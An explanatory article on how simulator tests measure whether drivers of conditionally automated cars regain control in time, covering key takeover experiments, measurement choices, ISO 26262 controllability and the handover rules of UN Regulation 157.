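# Testing human takeover from automated systems in simulators: can tests before release show that people regain control in time?

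## What a handover is and what a test of it must show

A handover, or takeover, is the passage of control from an automated system back to a person when the system reaches the limit of what it can do. Researchers have studied it most in cars with conditional automation, which drive themselves on certain roads while the person behind the wheel reads or watches a film. Manufacturers test the handover before selling these cars, mostly with people in driving simulators, and regulators accept the tests as part of the evidence that the cars are safe. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving, with a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

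### One handover, second by second

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The automation steers and holds the speed while the driver reads on a tablet. The vehicle in front suddenly changes lanes, revealing an accident that blocks the lane seven seconds ahead. At the same instant, the automation issues a takeover request by sounding a tone and lighting an icon on the instrument panel.

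In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues staged almost exactly this scene in a BMW simulator, with 32 of the company's employees and a visual search task instead of the reading. Half the participants got seven seconds' warning and half got five.

The driver hears the tone, looks up from the tablet to the road, and puts hands on the wheel and a foot to the pedals. The driver then has to work out which lane is closed, how fast the gap is shrinking, and whether anyone is alongside, which requires a glance in the left mirror and a look over the shoulder. Only then can the driver decide whether to brake or swerve into the middle lane, and act. In the seven-second group, the first deliberate braking came 3.1 seconds after the request on average and the first deliberate steering about 3.7 seconds after it, leaving the rest of the seven seconds for the manoeuvre. To exclude unintended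 movements, Gold and colleagues counted only steering of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 percent of its travel.

Understanding the scene is the only step in this sequence that no sensor records, so researchers infer it from where people look. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator that did not move. The most distracted group was playing Tetris on a tablet when the request to take over came. The table gives the time by which 90 percent of that group had completed each step.

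| Step | How the researchers detected it | 90% of drivers by |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the road | Eye tracker: first glance at the middle of the lane | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | Cameras inside the simulator | 6–7 s |
| Switches the automation off | Lever or brake pedal | 7–8 s |
| Checks mirror and speedometer | Eye tracker | 12–15 s |

These times are longer than those from the BMW simulator, partly because they describe the slower drivers and partly because the situation was less urgent. The automated car kept driving safely after the request, and stopped by itself if nobody had taken over within ten seconds. The last row matters most because some drivers seem to have switched the automation off several seconds before they knew how fast they were going or what was behind them.

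A quick response is therefore not enough. In *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*, Gold and Bengler point out that a driver may brake or steer without having assessed the situation correctly. They advise researchers to measure takeover quality (how well the person drives after taking control) as well as takeover time. In the BMW experiment, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had left the middle lane empty. Gold and colleagues note that some of these takeovers could have ended in a collision if there had been a car in the blind spot.

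### Who has to do what

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference for engineers, has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Handover research mostly concerns two of them:

- **Partial automation (Level 2)** steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. UN Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, places driver control assistance systems here.
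- **Conditional automation (Level 3)** does all the driving within set limits. The person may look away but must take over when the system issues a request. While the automation is on, this person is the fallback user.

In the older literature, German researchers wrote "highly automated" for roughly Level 3. The term is easily confused with SAE's "high automation" (Level 4), at which the car no longer needs a person to fall back on.

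The SAE levels describe the role a person is supposed to play. In SAE's example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A Level 3 label is therefore no evidence that the person in the seat is ready to take over. The FIA, the international motoring federation, also warns regulators in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against underestimating what they ask of the people who supervise these systems.

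United Nations rules call the takeover request a "transition demand", and SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, calls it a "request to intervene". Such requests are routine. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that bad weather, road works, tunnels and merging lanes can all end a stretch of automated driving. It adds that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 offerings, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

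*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of Level 3 lane-keeping systems at up to 130 km/h. If the fallback user does not respond, the regulation requires the system to reduce the danger itself through a minimal risk manoeuvre, typically by slowing the car to a stop. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or in its own lane, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. The regulation therefore permits operation above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

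The same regulation requires an approved system to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it operates. In the opening scene, the car should therefore stop well short of the wreck even if the driver goes on reading. The handover matters more when the automation has missed the obstacle, has lost a sensor, or meets a situation in which the regulation does not require it to avoid a collision.

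Some of those situations are edge cases, meaning rare events, or rare combinations of ordinary conditions, at or beyond the limits the designers had in mind. A fallen load at night, in heavy spray, where road works have left two sets of lane markings, would probably be an edge case. Road works, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck are not edge cases on their own, because the regulation classes them as unplanned events that are very likely to happen.

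A silent failure is a failure of the automation that produces no takeover request. For example, the car drifts out of its lane or heads for an obstacle it has not detected. The person must first notice that something is wrong, after being told there was no need to look. According to the SAE table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, fallback users must be receptive to system failures that affect the driving as well as to requests. But neither simulator experiment above tested responses to silent failures. Gold and colleagues told their participants that the system was flawless, and Kuehn and colleagues built a system that recognised and announced every one of its limits.

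### The claim as an inequality

The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the car reaches the hazard or the system limit. In a silent failure, it starts at the failure. Takeover time is the time from the request to the person's first deliberate steering or braking input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) also use this definition in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, but found that other researchers stop measuring earlier, for example when the hands touch the wheel. Anyone comparing published takeover times has to check how the researchers measured them.

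A handover succeeds if

*takeover time + time needed for the manoeuvre < time budget*

and the claim that a manufacturer has to support is that this holds for nearly all users in nearly all situations.

At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres every second, or about 233 metres in a time budget of 7 seconds. A driver who responds after 4 seconds has about 100 of those metres left, and stopping within them takes steady braking at about 5.6 m/s². A car can brake that hard on a dry road, but under Regulation 157 there is already an "imminent collision risk" when avoiding the collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more.

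The budget assumes constant speed, so the manoeuvre has to be converted to the same measure. A car braking from speed *v* at a deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds without braking. From 120 km/h, that is 2.1 seconds for braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres, and 3.3 seconds at 5 m/s². With a 7-second budget, the latest safe response is then 4.9 seconds after the request for the harder braking and 3.7 seconds for the more moderate braking. At a lower speed, the same budget allows a later response. In the Delft experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request also came 7 seconds ahead of a collision, but at 100 km/h. The distance was only 194 metres, yet a driver braking at 8 m/s² could wait until 5.3 seconds after the request, because stopping distance falls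 with the square of speed.

"Nearly all" is the most demanding part of the claim, and an average takeover time cannot show that it is met. In the BMW experiment, braking times in the seven-second group had a mean of 3.10 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.66. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in five would miss the 3.7-second deadline and about one in 300 would miss the 4.9-second one. The true shares are likely to be worse at the slow end, because takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, as Liang and colleagues report. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in simulated driving at 70 mph and recorded takeovers between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds after the request. The slowest driver would have covered some 800 metres in that time. Nothing dangerous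 lay ahead of these drivers, so they had no reason to hurry, and their times are weak evidence of how people respond in an emergency.

Lengthening the time budget helps only partly, because drivers also respond later. In the BMW simulator, drivers given five seconds started steering after 2.3 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds started after 3.7. The two extra seconds of warning therefore left only about 0.6 seconds more for the swerve. If the budget is very long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer, though they say the idea needs further investigation.

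### Three things called simulation

Manufacturers, researchers and regulators all speak of testing "in simulation", and they can mean quite different activities.

A driving simulator puts a real person on a simulated road. The equipment ranges from a seat box in front of three projection screens, as in the study by Kuehn and colleagues, to BMW's complete car body on a moving platform. A simulator test measures what people do, which is the left-hand side of the inequality.

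A driver model replaces the person with software. Its developers turn response times from earlier experiments into a formula or a distribution, then use it to simulate thousands of handovers. This costs little money and lets them explore combinations of conditions that would take years to test with volunteers. But if the original participants were young, alert and expecting a request to take over, the simulated response times will reflect drivers like them.

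A virtual test of the automation may involve no person, real or modelled. The driving software runs in simulated traffic while engineers check whether it brakes, keeps its lane and recognises its limits. The proposal for a global technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) combines virtual testing with track and real-world tests. Virtual tests bear on the right-hand side of the inequality because they can show whether and how early a request comes. Without a person in the test, however, even millions of virtual kilometres can't show whether people take over in time.

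### Absolute and relative validity

A test with a person in a simulator is only useful if its results apply on the road. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the real world. It has relative validity if it ranks conditions in the same order, though the values may differ. Suppose drivers in a simulator respond in 3.0 seconds to a tone and in 2.5 seconds to a tone with a vibrating seat, and that on the road they take 2.4 and 1.9 seconds. The simulator has relative but not absolute validity here, because it ranks the two warnings correctly but gives times that are 0.6 seconds too long.

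Relative validity is enough for choosing between the two warnings. It is not enough for the inequality, because the time budget on the right-hand side is in seconds on a real road. Knowing the direction of the error would help. If simulator times were reliably longer than road times, a system that passed in the simulator would pass on the road with time to spare. Some evidence points that way. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers responded faster on the road, in a partial version of a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle (a real car that seems to drive itself while a hidden human driver controls it). Kuehn and colleagues call their own simulator times an approximation, and add that such times correlate well with those from real vehicles. This correlation supports the ranking but is weaker support for the values, since two sets of times can correlate perfectly even if one is a full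 second too short throughout.

Researchers and regulators disagree about whether simulator tests can justify releasing a new system. Some think well-designed tests can be enough when combined with checks on the road and a minimal risk manoeuvre for people who do not respond. More sceptical people think simulator tests can only compare designs, and cannot show that people will regain control in time with a particular design. The strictest view is that no system should rely on a handover to be safe, however well people perform in the tests.

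## How a takeover test is run in a simulator

A takeover lasts a few seconds, and almost all the rest of a test prepares the participant for it. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, needed about 90 minutes per person to record 18 takeovers. Researchers' choices in preparing the test, such as whom to invite and what to tell them, affect how fast participants take over.

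The BMW experiment by Gold and colleagues is the classic example of a takeover test, and many later experiments use its seven-second time budget. One is the Delft experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, which shows how a university runs such a test today.

| | BMW, 2013 | Delft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32 BMW employees aged 19–57 | 57 people aged 18–72 |
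| Simulator | Complete car body on a moving platform | Seat, wheel, pedals and dashboard in front of three screens, no motion |
| Non-driving task | Visual search | Memory task |
| Automated driving before the request | About 14 minutes on average | 30–60 seconds |
| Event | Accident in the lane ahead at 120 km/h | Accident ahead at 100 km/h |
| Time budget | 5 s for half the people, 7 s for the rest | 7 s |
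| Takeovers per person | 1 | 9 |
| Takeovers analysed | 28 | 466 |

Gold and colleagues also put 17 employees through the same scene without automation or a warning tone, to see how people respond when they have been driving all along.

### Recruitment and briefing

The BMW participants were 28 years old on average, three quarters were men, and 15 of the 32 had been in a driving simulator before. The Delft researchers recruited a more varied group through emails, LinkedIn and flyers. However, they accepted only people who could drive without glasses, according to a second paper on the same experiment, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025). This was presumably because the eye tracker is itself worn like glasses. The rule excludes many ordinary drivers. Chu and colleagues recruited from their university's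 research pool and gave participants class credit, and nobody in their sample was over 44.

In *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, Hock, Kraus and colleagues (2018) recommend a mixed sample that includes people other than students. They also warn that the wording of the recruitment advertisement matters, because people who signed up to try a self-driving car may be reluctant to switch the automation off. A non-binding technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), suggests screening people with tests of perception, thinking and movement as well as by age, since drivers of the same age differ widely.

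The experimenters then brief participants on the system. Gold and colleagues presented theirs as flawless so that people would become absorbed in the search task. Hock and colleagues advise against this when the study examines trust. They recommend describing what the car can and cannot do but not its technology, because a participant who hears that the car has radar may conclude that it copes well with fog. They also recommend explaining what happens if participants fail to take over, and how a system limit differs from a malfunction. The car reliably detects a limit, such as the end of the motorway, whereas a malfunction, such as a failing sensor, is unpredictable.

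The BMW briefing therefore made the test harder in one respect, since people had no reason to watch the road and were probably more distracted than a wary owner would be. But it also made the test easier by promising that the car would always call on them in time to take over, which no manufacturer can promise.

### What the simulator reproduces

The simplest simulator is a desktop one with a computer screen, a gaming wheel and pedals. It can time how quickly a participant responds to a tone, but the view is narrow and the participant sits as if at a desk. A fixed-base cabin such as Delft's adds a proper driving position and a view through the side windows. BMW's simulator used a complete car body, with a 180-degree view, a separate projector for each side mirror, and a display behind the back seats for the rear-view mirror.

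**Motion.** In a fixed-base simulator, drivers see the car slow down but do not feel it. Hock and colleagues point out that this removes one of the cues people use to control speed. A moving platform restores part of the feeling. An emergency stop from 120 km/h at 8 m/s² takes about four seconds and 69 metres, which a platform with a few metres of travel cannot fully reproduce. The platform gives a short push at the start, then tilts the cabin forwards so that gravity presses the driver into the belt.

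The mismatch between what people see and what they feel also makes them ill. According to Hock and colleagues, 80 to 90 percent of participants in simulator studies report some symptoms, and between 5 and 30 percent cannot finish. Fixed-base simulators cause more sickness than moving ones. Sharp curves also make it worse, so the Delft researchers issued requests only on straight roads. Gold and colleagues lost four of their 17 manual drivers to sickness and technical problems. Drivers who drop out leave no takeover times, so the results describe people who tolerate simulators.

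Drivers may need longer to recognise a distant obstacle in a simulator with a low-resolution display than they would on the road. At 120 km/h, a driver seven seconds from a wrecked car is 233 metres away from it, and a car 1.8 metres wide covers less than half a degree of the driver's view at that distance. On a 4K screen that fills 60 degrees of the view, the car is about 28 pixels wide, which is roughly as much detail as normal eyesight can resolve. On a full-HD screen covering the same angle, it is 14 pixels wide.

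Simulators don't put participants in danger, which lets researchers stage crashes but also changes what participants care about. Hock and colleagues note that some participants may mind losing a high score in Tetris more than failing to take control of a simulated car. They recommend presenting driving as the main task and deducting money for crashes and traffic offences. They also repeat a common criticism that simulators show what people can do in a hazardous situation, but not what they would choose to do.

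### Practice and automated driving

Participants practise before the test because a simulator's brakes and steering respond differently from a real car's. Without practice, the experiment would partly measure how quickly people get used to the equipment. BMW's participants drove manually, switched the automation on and off, and learned what a takeover request looks and sounds like. Delft's participants had ten minutes, or longer if they asked for it. Hock and colleagues found that practice sessions in earlier studies lasted from two minutes to two days. They cite research in which the benefit levelled off after about five minutes, or eight for drivers over 65.

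The automation then takes over and the participant starts the non-driving task. Gold and colleagues used the Surrogate Reference Task, a standardised search for one shape among many similar ones. Participants did it in 30-second rounds with a minute's break between them, and a graph of their score kept them motivated. Half held a tablet and half used a screen in the centre console, which made no significant difference. In Delft, participants did an "n-back" task, which loads the memory. They watched a blue box jump around a screen and pressed a button whenever it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier.

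ISO accepts standard tasks like these, as well as things people are likely to do in a real car, such as reading or watching a film. The standard tasks make experiments easier to compare, but they omit some of the work of putting an object down. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read an article on a tablet. When they had to steer around something, they took 2.8 seconds if they were holding the tablet and 2.25 seconds if it was mounted in the car.

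The length of the automated drive also affects the result. ISO reports that people become drowsy faster in simulators than on the road, especially on long, monotonous drives. It suggests controlling drowsiness through the time of day, the participants' sleep the night before and the length of the drive. When the takeover request comes within a minute, as in Delft, participants are still fresh, so the test shows little about how someone would respond after sitting idle for an hour.

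### The event and the request

In the BMW experiment, the vehicle in front hid the accident until the takeover request, so that nobody could gain a head start by glancing up. Eye tracking still showed that the accident had caught four people's attention in a way that changed their reactions, so the researchers excluded them. This reduced the seven-second group to 13 people. The group's average braking time of 3.1 seconds was calculated from even fewer, because some steered around the wreck without braking.

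The two cars also handed over control differently. BMW's automation switched itself off as soon as the driver steered or braked. In Delft, drivers heard three beeps, read "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen, and had to press a button before the wheel and pedals would respond. Of the 513 takeovers recorded there, the researchers excluded 16 because the participant took control before the request or forgot to press the button. They excluded another 31 because of incomplete questionnaires and hardware faults.

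These exclusions make sense in a study of how long a takeover takes, but they would be a mistake in a test of whether a car is safe to sell. A safety test needs to find the drivers who would fail to take over in a real car, including those who turn the wheel and get no response because they forgot a button.

### What the instruments record

Researchers first measure the driver's physical response. Eye-tracking glasses film the eyes and the scene in front, and software works out when the driver first looks at the road. Gold and colleagues recorded separately when the eyes left the task and when they reached the road. Their car also detected when hands touched the wheel, and three cameras filmed the driver from different angles. The simulator's log then shows every movement of the wheel and pedals.

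The log also provides the measures of takeover quality:

- **Minimum time to collision** is the smallest value of the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 60 metres from a wreck and approaching it at 20 m/s has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The Delft researchers took the lowest value between the request and the lane change.
- **Peak acceleration** combines braking and swerving, because the tyres have to supply the grip for both. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² while swerving at 5 m/s² needs √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 m/s².
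- **Lane deviation** is how much the car wanders. Researchers usually calculate the standard deviation of its sideways position over a stretch of road after the takeover.
- **Collisions** are the plainest measure, but most experiments produce few. The Delft researchers saw none, so they had to compare drivers by how close they came and how abruptly they acted.

The quality measures can reveal problems that don't show up in response times. In the BMW experiment, peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² for the drivers with five seconds' warning, against 2.9 m/s² for the manual drivers who had the same time. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². Even with the extra two seconds, the distracted drivers were far less smooth than the manual drivers, although Gold and colleagues caution that simulated accelerations may differ from real ones. ISO cites an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues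 in which reading the news or watching a video did not delay people in grasping the wheel but made their steering worse afterwards.

A faster reaction can even come with a worse takeover. Chu and colleagues alerted drivers with a picture and a vibrating seat together. A plain red circle and a simple vibration produced a faster first reaction than signals showing where another car was approaching. But the plain alert also led to more violent manoeuvres, with an average peak acceleration of 9.1 m/s² against 7.6 m/s².

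*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines takeovers from driver assistance in everyday traffic and also analyzes what drivers do after their first input. It cautions that the time-to-collision calculation assumes constant speeds, so the value can keep falling while a driver is already braking hard enough to stop.

Finally, participants answer questionnaires. After each takeover, the Delft participants rated how satisfied they were with their performance and how worried they had been about an accident. They also used a slider to show how many seconds they would have added to or taken from the time budget. Most wanted more than seven seconds, even though nobody had crashed. Such answers help designers make a car comfortable, but they are weaker evidence about safety because they reflect the margin people felt they had.

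### When the clock stops

Takeover time depends on what counts as taking over. Gold and colleagues chose their thresholds for a takeover, 2 degrees of steering and 10 percent of brake travel, after looking at their data.

Suppose a driver starts turning the wheel 2.5 seconds after the request. The table shows the takeover time measured with each of three thresholds for a gentle lane change, in which the wheel turns at 4 degrees per second, and a sharp swerve, in which it turns at 20 degrees per second.

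| Steering threshold | Gentle lane change | Sharp swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 2.75 s | 2.55 s |
| 2° | 3.00 s | 2.60 s |
| 5° | 3.75 s | 2.75 s |

The choice of threshold changes the gentle driver's measured takeover time by one second, or 33 metres at 120 km/h, but changes the swerving driver's by only 0.2 seconds. A high threshold therefore makes calm drivers look slow. A low threshold can record a takeover too early. If the driver jogs the wheel by 1.2 degrees while grasping it at 1.5 seconds, the 1-degree threshold records a takeover at that moment, before any manoeuvre has started.

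Chu and colleagues timed the same takeovers in two ways. When drivers received the picture and vibration together, they first touched the brake or moved the wheel after 1.38 seconds on average and reached 2 degrees of steering after 2.13 seconds. With the picture alone, the averages were 1.61 and 2.50 seconds. The gap between the two measures comes partly from the steering threshold and partly from the researchers' instruction to brake first and then steer.

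Other studies use different events to mark the end of takeover time. *DeepTake* (2020) ends it when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel at once. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) ends it only when the steering has stayed settled for 1.5 seconds. The button press can come before the driver has done anything about the hazard, while the time until the steering settles includes part of the manoeuvre.

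The choice of measure can change the conclusion as well as the measured takeover time. Jarosch and colleagues describe a comparison by Marberger between people playing Tetris on a mounted tablet and people listening to an audiobook. The Tetris players looked at the road about two seconds later, but the groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched the automation off. A researcher would have judged Tetris a serious distraction from the glances alone but harmless from the hand movements alone. Jarosch and colleagues recommend developing standardised methods.

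### One surprise or nine takeovers

Gold and colleagues gave each person a single takeover and compared separate groups, so that nobody could learn from a first attempt. This design comes closest to the situation of an owner whose car issues an unexpected takeover request. It also requires many participants and simulator sessions, since 32 people yielded only 28 usable takeovers. The participants were partly prepared because they had encountered the request during practice, but they did not expect its timing or the wreck that prompted it.

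The Delft design produced over 16 times as many takeovers from fewer than twice as many people. Each person faced every combination of three traffic levels and three versions of the memory task. The researchers ordered the combinations in a Latin square, so that each came up equally often in each position and practice did not favour any of them. They also randomly varied when the takeover request came.

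These precautions protect the comparison between light and heavy traffic better than they protect the takeover times themselves. By the fifth session, a participant knows that a request will come within a minute and that they will have to move into the left lane. Random timing hides only the exact second of the request. The Delft researchers acknowledge that learning or anticipation may have affected their results. If it made people faster, the average over all nine takeovers underestimates how long an unpractised driver would take, even with a balanced order.

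## The view that tests before release can be enough

Vehicle safety engineers usually present a takeover experiment as one part of a longer argument. They work out what could go wrong, check that ordinary drivers can deal with it, and give the car a way to stop when a driver can't. If the people tested are a little too young, or the briefing leaves them a little too alert, one part of the argument is weaker, but the other parts may make up for it.

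### The argument step by step

Suppose engineers are developing a Level 3 car and want to know what happens when spray blinds its front camera at 120 km/h. They start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the fault could hurt someone, such as the car drifting out of its lane or running into slower traffic. They then define the response that would prevent the harm, such as taking the wheel and staying in the lane, and decide how soon the driver has to make it. That gives them a pass mark before the simulator tests begin. The BMW and Delft researchers did not need one because they were comparing conditions rather than judging a product.

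Next, the engineers test ordinary drivers in the worst situation they consider credible. For example, the driver might be absorbed in a tablet as the car rounds a bend with a truck in the next lane. Drivers who regain control in time there should also do so on an empty, straight road, so a few scenarios can stand in for thousands. This only works if the engineers have picked the right scenarios, and the worst one is not always obvious. An urgent scene looks harder than a calm one, but it also makes people respond faster, and some drivers in the calm Southampton experiment responded very late.

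If a driver fails to take over, the car performs the minimal risk manoeuvre. Invented figures can show how much these layers could achieve together. Suppose a fleet of cars issues 100,000 takeover requests, 1,000 of them in situations as hard as the one in the test. If one driver in ten fails in those situations, 100 takeovers go wrong. If the car then stops safely by itself in 95 of those cases, only five of the 100,000 requests lead to a dangerous event, even though drivers succeeded in only 90 percent of the hard situations.

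The calculation assumes that the car's ability to stop does not depend on whatever kept the driver from taking over in time. In practice, both may fail together. Heavy spray, for example, makes it harder for the driver to see the road and for the car to find a safe place to stop. If the car stopped safely in only half of the 100 cases, 50 dangerous events would remain instead of five. Engineers who rely on the layers therefore have to test the minimal risk manoeuvre in the same bad conditions as the drivers.

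### Why the tests take place in simulators

Nobody can responsibly put an unsuspecting driver in front of a real wreck on a motorway, and waiting for one to occur is impractical. If a car in automated mode came across a blocked lane once every 100,000 km, researchers would have to record about two million km to see 20 drivers deal with one. The 20 events would also differ in speed, visibility and traffic, so a failure might result more from the situation than from the warning.

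In a simulator, every driver meets the same wreck at the same distance. Engineers can redesign the warning after a failure, repeat the scene and see whether the change helped. A test track with soft dummy cars offers some of the same control and adds real braking forces. But people on a closed track know they are in a test, and few tracks can reproduce dense traffic at 120 km/h.

The industry does not claim that simulators can fully replace road tests. The *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), published by EUCAR, the European car makers' research association, argues that the technology has matured enough that road tests must answer key questions before a system goes on sale. The code came out of L3Pilot, a European research project in which more than 750 people tried 70 vehicles in seven countries. Road tests like these can show how people use a system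 on ordinary journeys, and simulators can add the emergencies that rarely happen on them.

### How ISO 26262 rates drivers' control

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the people involved could still avoid harm, which is called controllability. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) explains that these three ratings together give the hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the system, with D the most demanding.

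The table shows the controllability classes. The last column gives the resulting level for a potentially fatal hazard that arises in a common situation, such as a steering fault at motorway speed.

| Class | Who can avoid harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | None |
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers | B |
| C2 | At least 90% of drivers | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% of drivers | D |

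A manufacturer may sell a system with a C3 hazard if it develops the system to the stricter level, so these percentages are not pass marks for a car. In effect, the better drivers can cope, the less other safety work the manufacturer has to do. An engineer who isn't sure how distracted drivers will respond can choose C3 and assume they can't be relied on to regain control, which costs money but doesn't reduce safety. The dangerous error is to choose C1 because a test overstated drivers' ability to cope, since the electronics then get less scrutiny than they need.

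Putting a hazard in the right class is hard. *Agonising Over ASILS*, which classifies the hazards of electric motors built into a car's wheels, describes particular caution in quantifying controllability. The consultancy Kugler Maag points out that the classes refer to average drivers, so engineers first have to define an average driver. It adds that someone other than the driver may avoid the harm, such as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way.

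ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions. A camera that works as designed but cannot see through fog has not malfunctioned, so engineers treat this problem separately, as "safety of the intended functionality". L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2021) has a chapter on each kind of problem. Many takeover requests are of the second kind, because the car has reached a limit without anything breaking.

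### Twenty drivers out of twenty

The classes do not include a method for measuring what share of drivers can cope. European manufacturers had already agreed on a practical method for driver assistance. RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation* (2009) came from experts in an industry project co-funded by the European Commission. Under its rule, 20 ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system face the scenario, and all 20 must meet the pass criterion.

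A manufacturer can run a small test like this in a week or two, repeat it for each important scenario, and run it again after a redesign. The manufacturer also can't dismiss a failure as bad luck, since one failed driver is enough to fail the test. But passing is weaker statistical evidence than it sounds, because 20 successes out of 20 support a success rate of only about 85 percent, which is below even the threshold for C2. Defenders of the test can reply that the drivers faced the worst credible situation and that 85 percent is a lower bound on the success rate.

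The rule counts valid results, so the manufacturer has to decide beforehand which results are invalid. The Delft researchers excluded takeovers in which people forgot to press a button. If the manufacturer tested 22 people and excluded two for that reason, it could report 20 successes out of 20.

RESPONSE 3 also wrote its rule for assistance systems, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 driver may have been watching a film for an hour, so a successful takeover depends on much more than driving skill. L3Pilot's code keeps a section on controllability and tests with customers, but it also has sections on driver monitoring, trust and misuse, training, and whether drivers know which mode the car is in. An engineer who adopted the 20-driver rule without these additions would be testing only the last few seconds, when the driver takes back control.

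### What Regulation 157 requires

United Nations Regulation 157, in the version in force since January 2023, specifies what the car does when the driver needs to take back control. The table shows what happens in a car travelling at 120 km/h if the driver never responds. It assumes that the car holds its speed until the minimal risk manoeuvre begins and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for that manoeuvre.

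| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and stops films and other entertainment on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Steps up the warning and adds a signal that the driver can feel | 133 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 333 m |
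| 18 s | Comes to a standstill | 472 m |

The driver can take control at any point, including while the car is slowing down, and the automation keeps driving until then. This makes the handover gentler than in many experiments. Emergency braking and stability control must stay on after the driver takes over, which gives some protection against a clumsy takeover. The regulation requires entertainment to stop only on the car's own displays, so it does not cover a tablet or phone that the driver brought along.

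The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait before it starts to stop by itself. They are not a guaranteed time budget, because the hazard may be closer than that. The regulation gives drivers more time for events known in advance, such as the exit where the automated stretch ends. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver does nothing. At 120 km/h, on the assumptions above, that means at least 472 metres ahead, or a time budget of 14 seconds, twice as long as BMW's.

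When an event is unplanned, the car only has to ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. If it detects a fallen load 200 metres ahead, six seconds away, it must also be able to stop in time by itself, which takes braking at 2.8 m/s². If it detects the load at 100 metres, it would have to brake at 5.6 m/s². That is above 5 m/s², the level at which the regulation treats a collision as imminent, so the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. It may delay giving up control until the danger has passed.

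The other exception to the ten-second rule is a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit. The car may then start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once and brake harder than 4 m/s². It should still aim to return control to the driver safely. But the regulation allows for the car no longer meeting all the requirements in this state, so the backup is least dependable in some of the situations where the car most needs it.

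### Where the ten seconds come from

Regulation 157 gives no reason for the figure and cites no experiment where it sets the rule. The closest match among the experiments described so far is the one by Kuehn and colleagues, whose simulated car also stopped by itself after ten seconds. Nine in ten of their most distracted drivers switched the automation off with at least two seconds to spare.

In the same experiment, some drivers in the group had not yet checked the mirror and speedometer after ten seconds, so they would still lack an overview of the traffic when the car began to stop. The figure covers nine drivers in ten, so it does not show how long the slowest tenth would have needed. Supporters of the rule can answer that the minimal risk manoeuvre is meant for these drivers, and that ten seconds need not be enough for everyone as long as the car can stop safely for the rest.

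That answer is persuasive if the car can reach the hard shoulder, but less so if it stops in a motorway lane. Someone who needed 11 seconds would also be taking over while the car was already braking, which is a little harder than the takeover they were preparing for.

### Checking the driver before the request

A test result applies only to drivers in a similar condition to the participants. If everyone in the simulator was awake and wearing a seat belt, the result does not apply to a driver who has fallen asleep. To address this, Regulation 157 requires the car to check on its driver throughout the trip. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

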